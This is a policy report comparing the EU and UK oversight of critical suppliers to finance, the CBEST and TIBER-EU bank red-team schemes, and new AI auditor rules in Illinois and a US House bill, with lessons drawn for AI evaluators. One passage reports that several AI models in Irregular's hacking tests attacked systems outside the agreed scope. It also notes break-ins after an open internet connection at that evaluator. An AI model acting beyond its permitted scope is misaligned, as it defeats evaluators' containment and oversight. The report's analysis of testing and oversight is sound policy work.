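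Huertas and Schmidt stress that designation leaves financial firms with full legal responsibility for managing their suppliers, and that EU oversight alone is unlikely to be enough. But a busy purchasing department may still ask fewer questions about a supplier on an official list. The list ranks suppliers by the harm their failure would cause, so a badly run company could be on it because so many firms depend on it.

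A deeper objection is that DORA makes large suppliers safer without reducing concentration. Regulators cannot limit a provider's market share or make its customers switch just because it has become too big. The Joint Committee of the ESAs still described concentration among IT providers as high in its report on 2025. Oversight might even increase concentration, because large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones and may seem a safer choice under supervision.

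ESMA says the aim is for critical providers to manage risk better, and the authorities never promised to break up the market. A provider that fails less often is worth having even if everyone still depends on it. Overseers also check whether customers can move their data and software elsewhere, which should make it easier to switch.

Pressure to diversify also comes from outside the designation process. Alexander (2026) reported in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that risk officers and regulators saw concentration as a barrier to resilience. In November the ECB advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

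Customers can diversify only if there are other suppliers. Where there are none, they may need to build a fallback together. Denmark's central bank has recommended one for the country's banks, with a secure central store of essential deposit data and emergency platforms for basic payments. It would let people receive their salaries, transfer money and use their cards during a long outage at a major bank or system.

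## United Kingdom: the critical third parties regime

British financial regulators can order a supplier designated as a "critical third party" to fix a weakness, whereas the EU's overseers can only recommend a fix. These suppliers may serve banks, insurers, payment companies, clearing houses or other regulated financial firms, but the regime deals mainly with services whose failure could harm the financial system as a whole.

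### Five years from warning to designation

The regime began with a warning from the Financial Policy Committee, a Bank of England body that looks for threats to the whole financial system. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the committee had monitored the risk from shared suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly.

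HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) set out the government's plans, and Parliament created the powers for the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The regulators published their rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on January 1, 2025. They bind only suppliers that the Treasury has designated, and it designated none for the next 18 months. During that period, in October 2025, an Amazon outage disrupted several British banks.

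Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, had been urging the government for some time to start designating suppliers, according to HSF Kramer (2026). In January 2026 it told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not "feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI-related incident (mallowstreet's *Treasury moves to regulate cloud providers*).

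The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of 2026, and it announced them on July 10. It normally allows about six months for a designation, including three for the supplier to respond, so the standard process accounts for only a third of the 18-month wait. Poor data may explain some of the rest. Financial firms do not have to send regulators a yearly register of their important suppliers until March 2027, so the regulators had to rely on occasional surveys and other information. The EU collected its registers before choosing its critical providers.

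The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names four companies:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The Treasury described them as the largest cloud suppliers to the UK financial sector, and all four corporate groups are also on the EU's list. The designations met the committee's deadline for cloud companies, but the UK list contains no specialist AI developer. Hillier welcomed the designations and said the government might eventually need to designate specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to add more suppliers but to keep the total small.

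### The legal test

Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which the 2023 act amended, the Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Because the test includes confidence, an outage that cost banks little money could still meet it if customers began to doubt that they could withdraw their savings.

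The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains how the regulators apply these factors when they recommend a supplier. They look first at concentration, including whether the customers are systemically important. They then consider how, and how fast, trouble with the service could spread through the financial system. They may also consider whether customers could find a substitute with enough spare capacity, and whether the supplier has direct access to customers' data or other assets.

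The British test has no numerical thresholds, so a small change in customers' assets would not decide whether Norvik, the invented trade-checking company, qualified. The regulators would have to show how Norvik's failure could threaten the wider system, for example by stopping a clearing house, and not just that Norvik is important to investment firms.

Unlike DORA, the British regime covers all kinds of services, so a similar law for AI evaluation could include audits and expert opinions. The regulators do not usually recommend suppliers for designation if another British regulator already oversees their resilience, and they exclude companies that serve only their own corporate group.

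A supplier cannot volunteer to be designated as a critical third party. Four organisations asked for a way to opt in when the regulators consulted on the rules, partly because they feared that designated suppliers would gain an advantage. The regulators replied in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) that they had no power to create an opt-in, since every designated supplier has to meet the legal test.

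### One decision-maker, three regulators

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, though it can act without one. Each designation is a public legal instrument that needs no vote in Parliament, and the Treasury can withdraw it if the supplier stops meeting the test.

Three regulators then oversee the supplier together. The Bank of England is responsible for clearing houses and payment systems, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial markets and firms' treatment of customers. Each has issued its own rules, but the duties are identical. The regulators must consult one another before using their powers, and they meet every year to review each supplier's main risks and agree what the supplier should do about them. They then write to the supplier with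 their concerns.

The regulators mainly oversee "systemic third party services", which are services to financial firms where a failure of the service could threaten the financial system. This oversight does not cover Amazon's sales of computing power to retailers, and most of the rules do not apply to minor services that Amazon sells to banks. The regulators can still ask about a minor service, for instance if banks are adopting it so quickly that it may soon become systemic. Angus McFadyen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, described the designated companies as "under oversight, not supervision" in the firm's *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

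The Treasury designates a particular legal entity, but the relevant equipment or staff may belong to another company in the same group. The regulators can demand information from that company, but they can enforce the rules only against the designated one.

### Duties and deadlines

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) starts with six fundamental rules. A critical third party must:

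1. act with integrity;
2. act with skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. manage risk effectively;
5. organise its affairs responsibly;
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators.

The first five apply only to systemic services. The sixth applies to everything the supplier provides to financial firms, so a supplier cannot withhold relevant information just because it concerns a minor product.

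Eight more detailed operational requirements cover governance, risk management, the supply chain, technology and cyber security, changes to services, mapping, incident management and the ending of a service. Under the mapping requirement, the supplier must document the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service, and how they depend on one another. The supplier must also prepare to help customers recover their data and move elsewhere if the service ends.

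The supplier sets a "maximum tolerable level of disruption" for each systemic service. In their draft guidance, the regulators expected this limit to be compatible, where possible, with the limits customers had set for their own services, but they dropped that expectation after consultation. A cloud company could therefore decide that eight hours without its database service is tolerable, even though a bank that relies on it can cope with only four. The supplier must tell customers its limit, so the bank would at least know it needed a fallback.

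The main tests and reports have fixed deadlines, which for the first four suppliers run from July 13, 2026.

| Duty | First deadline | Deadline for the first four | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment of compliance | 3 months | October 2026 | Every year |
| Map of each systemic service | 12 months | July 2027 | Regular updates |
| Scenario tests | 12 months | July 2027 | At least every year |
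| Incident exercise with customers | 12 months | July 2027 | At least every two years |

A scenario test checks whether a service can survive or recover from a specified severe disruption. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) tells suppliers to assume that the disruption has already happened, so they cannot pass by arguing that it is unlikely. Suppose a supplier with an eight-hour limit tests the loss of its main data centre and restores the service in five hours. It could then repeat the test during a major software upgrade, with key engineers unavailable. If recovery now takes 11 hours, the supplier should tell the regulators in its self-assessment that it cannot stay within its limit under those conditions.

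Suppliers choose their own scenarios, so they could pick easy ones. The regulators therefore expect to see the proposed scenarios in advance and can ask for others. They also warn that a certificate is limited evidence, because it may confirm that a company has a recovery plan and tests it regularly without showing whether the tests are demanding or the plan would work in a particular crisis.

The incident exercise tests communication as well as recovery. The supplier simulates a serious incident with a representative sample of its customers, who judge whether its information and support would arrive in time to be useful. Customers do not have to take part, but the regulators say that participating is in their interest and that an exercise needs enough customers to be effective. Afterwards, the supplier reports to the regulators and shares the results with the firms that use the service.

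### Reporting an incident

When a real incident occurs, the supplier reports in stages to the regulators and the affected customers. The first report is due "as soon as is practicable", with no limit in hours, and describes the incident, its cause if known, and the expected recovery time. Further reports follow whenever the situation changes significantly. The final report explains the root causes, the repairs, and how likely the incident is to happen again.

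Unlike the American rule, the British definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended", but suppliers only have to report serious disruptions. Irregular's open internet connection would probably have qualified, given the attacks that followed.

The first report to the regulators must also name the affected customers. Under an equivalent rule for AI testing, Irregular would have had to give a regulator the names of all four developers soon after Anthropic alerted it in late July.

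### Orders and bans, but no fines

The regulators can direct a critical third party to do something or to stop doing it. For example, they could order Norvik to move its backup system to another site. A direction can take effect immediately if the regulators reasonably think this is necessary. When they issue a direction to reduce a threat to the financial system, the supplier is not liable for damages over actions it takes to comply. Without that protection, a supplier might hesitate to shut down a dangerous service because customers could sue. Suppliers can challenge a direction before a tribunal.

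The regulators can also demand documents, open an investigation, and obtain a warrant to enter premises. They can require a report from a "skilled person", an independent expert appointed by either the regulators or the supplier. If the supplier appoints the expert, their contract must waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the expert from telling the regulators about serious problems. AI evaluators who need a developer's approval before they publish have no similar guarantee that they can disclose such problems.

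If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can publicly censure it, restrict its services to financial firms, or ban it from providing them. They can also forbid firms to use it. A-Team Insight, contrasting the regime with DORA, points out that the regulators cannot fine the supplier.

The heaviest sanction, a ban, is hard to use. The regulators can impose one only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, but the Treasury designates a supplier because losing its services could threaten either. An immediate ban on Amazon's cloud would almost certainly fail this test, but a ban on taking new financial customers might pass, because existing customers would keep their service. The regulators' practical power over the largest suppliers therefore rests on directions, limited restrictions and the threat of bad publicity.

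### Planning to leave a supplier

As in the EU, designation leaves banks and insurers responsible for managing their own suppliers. For every material outsourcing contract, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a firm to have an exit plan and a business continuity plan for keeping its services running through a disruption. The exit plan has to cover both planned and stressed exits. In a planned exit, the firm changes supplier for commercial or strategic reasons and can usually count on an orderly handover. In a stressed exit, it has to leave because the supplier has failed or become insolvent.

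The PRA lets a firm choose how to leave a supplier, as long as the firm's important services continue. It could take the work back in-house, move it to another supplier or find some other workable method. The firm should start planning before it signs the contract, while it is still investigating possible suppliers and can identify a backup among them. It should also work out the cost, time and staff that leaving would require, decide which data to recover first, and set measurable criteria for a successful exit.

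The firm should then test the plan as far as it reasonably can. A full rehearsal might mean moving a live banking system, so the PRA accepts partial tests. A bank that keeps copies of its data outside the cloud might check that they match the originals. Firms should also consider temporary arrangements, such as a contractual right to keep using a supplier's technology after the contract ends.

In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for losing the companies that administered their policies. Good plans included working with other insurers that used the same supplier and agreeing contract terms that let the supplier's staff transfer to the insurer. The PRA also praised insurers that recognised the difficulty of "step-in rights", which allow a customer to take over a failing supplier's operations. Customers that share the same staff and systems cannot all take control of them.

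### The Amazon outage of October 20, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) suffered a large outage on October 20, 2025. According to International Business Times UK's *AWS Outage Affects Major UK Banks*, it began at around 8 a.m. British time and left three Lloyds Banking Group brands (Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland) unable to process online banking or payments. Holyrood's *Banks among companies hit by AWS internet outage* (2025) also lists Royal Bank of Scotland among the companies hit. Retail Banker International (2025) reported an estimate that the problems at the three Lloyds brands affected up to 25 per cent of UK consumers.

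MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* reports that the outage also brought down the tax authority's website and the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed. The group's data business is itself one of the EU's critical providers, so firms that did not use AWS directly could still have depended on it through a supplier.

The fault was in Amazon's infrastructure in the United States, in the system that translates a database service's name into the numerical address computers use to reach it. Reports of problems peaked between 9 and 10 a.m., according to Nation.Cymru. At 11:35, a little over three and a half hours after the outage began, Amazon said it had fully dealt with the underlying fault. The banks' recovery times are less certain, because some AWS users still had delays while Amazon cleared a backlog.

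An exit plan could have done little for the banks that morning. Even if a bank could move its main systems to another supplier in 30 days, which would be extremely fast, the move would take about 200 times as long as Amazon took to deal with the fault. The bank would have been back online before its managers had decided whether to leave, and a rushed move could have caused a worse failure than the outage. The PRA calls a stressed exit a "last resort", for disruptions that a firm cannot manage in other ways.

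For an outage lasting hours, a bank needs a fallback that is already running. The PRA's suggestions include using data centres in several regions, keeping some systems on the bank's own premises, and having a backup supplier. Spreading work across one supplier's regions may not be enough. During the outage, Amazon warned that some of its global services relied on the affected American region, in a notice reproduced by Payment Expert's *Live AWS outage what we know so far* (2025). A British bank with two AWS sites in Europe could have lost functions at both, a common-cause failure.

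A second supplier or an in-house system would avoid that problem but would cost much more, since the bank has to maintain it all year to cover a few hours of disruption. Duplicating only the most urgent functions, such as card payments and account balances, is a cheaper compromise. Preparing an exit plan can help the bank choose those functions, because it has to work out which data and systems it would need first.

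Exit plans matter more if a supplier collapses or withdraws for good, but many firms may then need the same alternative suppliers. Each of Amazon's customers might have a realistic plan to move to Microsoft or Google, yet neither company might have enough spare capacity or engineers to take them all at once. A bank cannot discover this by testing its own plan, but regulators can if they compare many firms' plans and ask the suppliers how many new customers they could take in a month.

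The Treasury had not yet designated Amazon, so the company had no duty under the new rules to report the incident to British regulators or to have rehearsed such an incident with its customers. Those duties might not have prevented the fault, but they could have given the banks earlier and more useful information. They would have applied to a fault in America because the rules cover systemic services wherever the supplier carries them out.

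### How it differs from the EU regime

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any kind | Technology only |
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| How they choose | Judgement | Numerical screen, then judgement |
| First designations | 4, in July 2026 | 19, in November 2025 |
| Can a supplier apply? | No | Yes |
| Power over the supplier | Binding directions | Non-binding recommendations |
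| Fines | None | For failing to cooperate |

The British approach also addresses more directly the worry that customers will mistake designation for official approval. A critical third party may state that the Treasury has designated it, but it must not imply that the regulators endorse it or that its services are better than a competitor's. Nine organisations told the regulators during the consultation that the rule would not entirely work, because firms would see designated suppliers as safer however those suppliers advertised. The regulators answered that the cost of compliance might offset any advantage, and that a bank could not justify its choice of supplier on the designation alone.

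Other critics think the regime goes too far. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) called the regulators' powers seemingly disproportionate and questioned whether direct oversight duplicates the checks that firms must already make. The two overlap somewhat, but Lloyds could not have made Amazon rehearse an outage with its other financial customers. The complaint about excessive powers is strongest for directions, which the regulators can issue whenever they consider it necessary or expedient for their objectives.

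The regulators estimate that the regime will bring the UK net benefits of £5 million to £62 million a year. They put the cost of one failure at the bank TSB in 2018 at £387.5 million, so preventing an incident of that size would be worth more than six years of benefits at the top of their range. It is not yet known whether the regime can prevent such an incident, because the first four suppliers have until July 2027 to complete their first scenario tests and exercises.

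## How banks' own red-team testers are approved

British and EU regulators designate only the suppliers whose failure could do the most damage. They use accreditation instead for the suppliers that most resemble AI red teams, the security firms that banks hire to break into their live computer systems. Any firm that meets a set standard can do this work, and a regulator follows each test from start to finish.

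In the UK, these tests are run under CBEST, a scheme that began in 2014. The EU's equivalent, TIBER-EU, dates from May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU*. Tests under both schemes imitate a full attack on a bank, its staff and its suppliers by the kinds of criminals or hostile states most likely to target it, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system.

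### A CBEST test, step by step

Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator can request a test as part of its regular supervision or after an incident, or a bank can ask for one itself. The bank then forms a control group of a few senior people, who run the test and keep it secret from their colleagues. The staff who defend the bank's systems must not know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

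A test takes about 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. During scoping, the regulator chooses which of the bank's important services to test, and the control group identifies the systems behind them. Together they decide what the attackers should try to achieve. For a payment service, the goal might be to gain the ability to redirect a transfer.

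The bank hires a threat intelligence provider to work out who might attack and how, and a penetration tester to carry out the attack. The tester needs permission to attack every system in scope, since hacking without it could break the Computer Misuse Act.

The intelligence work takes about ten weeks. The provider studies the bank from the outside as an attacker would, looking for leaked information and exposed servers, and writes realistic scenarios. If it finds a serious weakness, it must tell the control group immediately. The bank can fix the weakness, and the testers can later act as if it were still there. The regulator holds a workshop on the scenarios, and the provider must take the regulator's comments into account before finishing the reports.

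The penetration testing phase takes about 14 weeks. The testers work on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and usually report to the bank and the regulator every week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, with the regulator's agreement. Otherwise the testers could spend the whole test on one strong defence and never examine what is behind it.

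The control group can halt the test at any time if it might damage a system or disrupt an important service. If an attack would be destructive, the bank can let the testers continue until they are able to do the damage, then make them stop.

The testers normally submit a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They also estimate what they could have achieved with more time, since real attackers may prepare for months. The bank removes details such as server names before sending the report to the regulator, so the regulator doesn't accumulate instructions for attacking banks. The test has no pass or fail grade. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator tracks the repairs, often for six to 12 months or longer.

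Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank has manipulated the test, for example by leaving weak systems out of scope, warning its defenders or pressing for a favourable report. A similar duty could help AI evaluators who depend on a developer for access, because reporting pressure when required to might harm the relationship less than choosing to complain.

### How a TIBER-EU test differs

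National authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but DORA requires tests of this kind for the financial firms that authorities select. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a handbook for following them. For each test, the authority assigns a test manager who has to approve more of the steps than a British regulator does.

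| Step | CBEST | TIBER-EU test under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Regulator chooses the services; bank and regulator agree the targets | Bank proposes; its board and the authority approve |
| Hiring testers | Bank chooses from accredited firms | Bank chooses; authority can block the choice |
| Scenarios | Provider writes them; regulator comments | Bank selects at least three; authority approves the report |
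| Attack plan | Bank approves | Bank and authority approve |
| Halting the attack | Bank | Bank |
| Repairs | Bank plans; regulator tracks | Bank plans; authority receives the plan |

The attack must last at least 12 weeks, which is at least 28 times as long as Irregular typically gets for its simulations. Some of that difference is reasonable because human testers work more slowly than AI models and have to avoid detection. But 12 weeks also gives testers time to question a strange result, and Irregular barely has time to do that.

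Testers must not destroy equipment without permission, make uncontrolled changes to data, attack systems outside the agreed scope or disclose results without authorisation. The ECB also wants contracts to rule out blackmail, threats and bribery. Testers need "kill switches" tied to the test's scope and dates. After the test, they remove their malware and securely delete any passwords they obtained.

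Several models in Irregular's tests did what the rule on scope forbids. A human tester who ignores that rule risks prosecution and losing their career, but those penalties don't apply to a model. An AI test therefore needs a technical barrier in addition to the rule, such as the sealed test environment that Anthropic now asks for.

If the bank's staff discover the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the attackers and defenders can finish the test together. The test manager can declare a test invalid, for instance because someone cheated or failed to keep the test secret. The bank may continue the test for its own benefit, but it will not get the certificate that lets authorities in other EU countries accept the result.

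The testers report within four weeks after the attack ends. The defenders then write their own account of what they noticed, and both teams replay the attack step by step. For every weakness, the bank's repair plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible and the risk of not fixing it.

### What the tests find

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, covers 13 tests. The testers' tactics succeeded 469 times, an average of about 36 per test. Many weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks failed to check who was calling. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a malicious insider or an attempt to trick staff.

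These problems are familiar. In its 2024 guide to CBEST, the Bank of England said that earlier results showed the importance of basic security. The repeated findings suggest that publishing the lessons is not enough to make other firms act on them. They do not prove that the tests fail, since different firms take part each year and a firm may fix everything its testers find.

Firms also scored their own threat intelligence work and beat their targets in every area. Those scores measure how well a firm studies its attackers rather than how well it keeps them out, but a regulator that saw only the scores would have thought much better of the firms' security than one that also saw the test results.

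### How testers qualify

A British tester has to satisfy both a regulator and CREST, an industry body that sets standards for security companies. Before admitting a company, CREST examines its quality controls, information security, insurance, and policies on complaints and conflicts of interest. Members then go through a lighter check each year, according to CREST. CREST has also published standards for penetration testing that uses AI.

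To qualify for CBEST, a CREST member company must also pass a separate Bank of England accreditation process and employ people who have passed specialist CREST exams. These people sign off all the major work. The exams for penetration testers cover both attack techniques and how to manage risks to live systems.

The EU relies more on checking each team before each test. Article 27 of DORA, as reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, requires testers to have specific expertise and the "highest suitability and reputability". They must also hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. They need independent assurance that they manage the risks of testing properly, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

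To meet the Commission's rules on expertise, an external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Its members must have taken part in at least five previous assignments between them, and the company must supply five references. Staff who provide threat intelligence cannot help defend the bank at the same time. One company can provide both the threat intelligence and the red team, but it must use separate staff for each.

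Banks can sometimes use their own employees as testers, with the authority's approval. The employees must have worked for the bank or a technology company in its group for the previous 12 months, and the threat intelligence must come from outside. The ECB recommends adding at least one experienced outsider to lead the testing, because employees already know how the bank detects intruders. A mixed team still counts as internal.

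Article 26, reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires a bank that uses its own staff as testers to bring in external testers for every third test. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use external testers. Tests are normally three years apart, so a smaller bank could go nine years between external tests. A rule like the one for significant banks would make outside red-teaming compulsory for AI developers.

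### Testing a supplier that several banks share

DORA lets banks that depend on the same technology supplier take part in a pooled test, in which one red team attacks the supplier for all of them. Without pooling, if five banks used the same payment software, five red teams might attack the software company at different times, each needing at least 12 weeks.

The authorities agree on one bank to direct the test, and that bank's authority normally leads the supervision. Each bank assesses the risks to its own systems, while the lead bank assesses the risks of testing several banks together. At least one scenario must target the supplier's own systems. The ECB advises limiting the number of participants because coordination quickly becomes difficult.

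Pooling saves a lot of skilled labour and spares the supplier repeated attacks, but any weakness the team misses stays hidden from all five banks. The same would be true of five AI developers that shared an evaluator. The banks could reduce this risk by using a different team for the next pooled test, though they would then lose some of the first team's knowledge.

### Accreditation and designation

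Accreditation sets a minimum standard for every tester, whether or not the tester is important to the financial system. Designation applies only to the few suppliers whose failure would do the most harm.

Prism Infosec is one of 16 firms with CBEST accreditation, according to RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks*. If it closed, its clients could look for a replacement among the other 15. Financial firms would find it much harder to replace Amazon's cloud business, which the Treasury has designated.

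Accreditation does not prevent concentration. Every British bank could hire the same accredited tester without breaking the rules, and if that tester failed, they would all lose it. The regulators follow every CBEST test, so they could notice this pattern by counting each testing firm's clients, and then consider whether a firm with many clients needed closer oversight.

Accreditation can also create a shared weakness. If CREST's exams left out an important new attack technique, testers at all 16 firms might overlook it. The intelligence provider's research offers some protection, because each test has to reflect current threats to the bank being tested.

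### Does accreditation widen supply?

The 16 firms accredited to work on CBEST tests make up about one in 20 of CREST's roughly 300 member companies. A bank has even fewer to choose from, because some firms qualify for only one of the two roles. The security company LRQA (2025) describes itself as one of "only a handful" that can do both.

This market is still much less concentrated than AI evaluation may be. If the 16 firms had equal shares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625, compared with the rough score of 5,200 for AI hacking tests. The true figure for the 16 firms is higher, since some must win more work than others.

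The workload also looks manageable. The 13 tests in the latest report needed 26 appointments, one for each role in each test, or about 1.6 per accredited firm. But these firms have other clients, and demand is growing. In 2024 British regulators introduced STAR-FS, a related scheme that extends such testing to more financial firms, and DORA has made regular tests compulsory for many European financial firms.

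Regulators expect banks to plan for shortages of testers. The Bank of England warns that a test's timetable depends partly on whether providers are available, and the ECB tells banks to start hiring early to avoid bottlenecks. If a European bank shows that it cannot find a fully qualified provider, the European Commission lets it hire one that does not meet some requirements, such as those on experience or references. The bank must take steps to reduce the extra risk, and the authority can still reject the choice. This exception allows tests to go ahead during a shortage, but it lowers the standard for testers when good ones are scarce.

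Accreditation alone probably reduces the supply of testers, because it rules out firms that a bank might otherwise have hired. It can also increase supply indirectly by making lesser-known firms easier to trust, since a bank that cannot judge a tester's skill might otherwise choose only well-known firms. Compulsory testing increases supply more, because it gives firms a reason to pay for the exams and insurance. There is no count of qualified testers from before CBEST to show which effect has been stronger.

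The effect of an experience requirement depends on whether newcomers can get the experience. A security firm can earn the five references it needs by testing retailers or hospitals before it works for a bank. AI evaluators can practise on public models, but only developers can give them experience with unreleased ones. If an AI scheme required five previous tests of unreleased models, developers would in effect decide who could qualify, and most of the approved evaluators would be the few they already use.

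## Rules and standards for AI evaluators so far

Nobody needs a licence or a specialist qualification to evaluate an AI model, whereas a firm needs official accreditation to run a test attack on a British bank under CBEST. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers, and Congress is considering a bill that would license some of the organisations that check those developers. The EU has a code of practice on external evaluators, and evaluators have written their own voluntary standard. Nearly all of these rules cover evaluators' competence and independence, and only the federal bill would require anyone to check how many evaluators there are.

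### The Illinois act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

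The audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A research lab that earns little can therefore qualify through its parent company's revenue.

From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed the act's rules on the framework and related reports. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

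The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The state does not license auditors or approve them in advance. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by subcontracting specialists, which gives developers more choice. But if several firms used the same specialists, developers with different auditors would still share a weakness. The audit report has to list everyone who worked on it, so readers could spot the overlap unless the developer had grounds to redact the names.

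Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, for example, Goodfire could not have audited OpenAI. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The act does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer or how many developers can share an auditor, and it does not require developers to change auditors after a few years.

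The developer must show the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain what it removed and why. The redacted copy also goes to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

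A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The act makes no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor. But $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to hire an auditor it does not want.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. This description is accurate for company practices, but less so for the models themselves. A developer's framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. The act also puts no duties on a company like Irregular when it runs a hacking test.

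The act's incident rule probably would not have covered the fault at Irregular either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the break-ins of 2026 probably don't qualify. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other incidents that count are catastrophic harm, tampering with or theft of a model that leads to injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model.

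### How many audits Illinois will need

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that the Illinois act "describes a profession that does not exist". How much this matters depends partly on how many auditors the state needs.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as developers that would be audited under an early federal draft bill, which had the same $500 million revenue threshold as the Illinois act. Meta very probably qualifies too. Microsoft, Amazon and several Chinese companies exceed the revenue threshold and train their own models, but it is less certain that each has passed the computing threshold and does business in Illinois. A reasonable guess is that five to ten developers qualify, which means five to ten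 audits a year.

A better count of covered developers should be available before the audits begin. Starting January 1, 2027, they must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed.

There is no standard size for such an audit, but Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI gives a rough estimate of two person-years (six people working for four months). If every Illinois audit took as much work, five to ten of them would take 10 to 20 person-years annually. METR lists 25 technical staff, so the audits could occupy 40 to 80 per cent of an organisation of its size. A large consulting firm could easily take on that much work, but it would be a heavy load for the specialists who now do most outside evaluation.

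### The federal proposals

On June 4, 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It proposed a new kind of licensed evaluator, the independent verification organisation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, would issue the licences. The organisations would check whether large developers followed their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the audits would happen twice a year.

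The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which could have suspended the Illinois audits before they began. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* said many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass because some in industry and various members of Congress opposed it.

In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier AI into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but divides developers into two tiers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

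| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Who does them | Any competent, independent third party | A licensed organisation must do the ongoing assessment |

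The licensed organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If there were eight large developers, five of them very large, they would need eight audits and at least ten assessment reports a year. Ongoing assessment could also take far more staff than a yearly audit. Five teams the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, working all year, would total 30 people, more than METR's entire listed technical staff.

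To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and the names of its subcontractors. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensing to writing technical standards into law because best practice changes as models improve.

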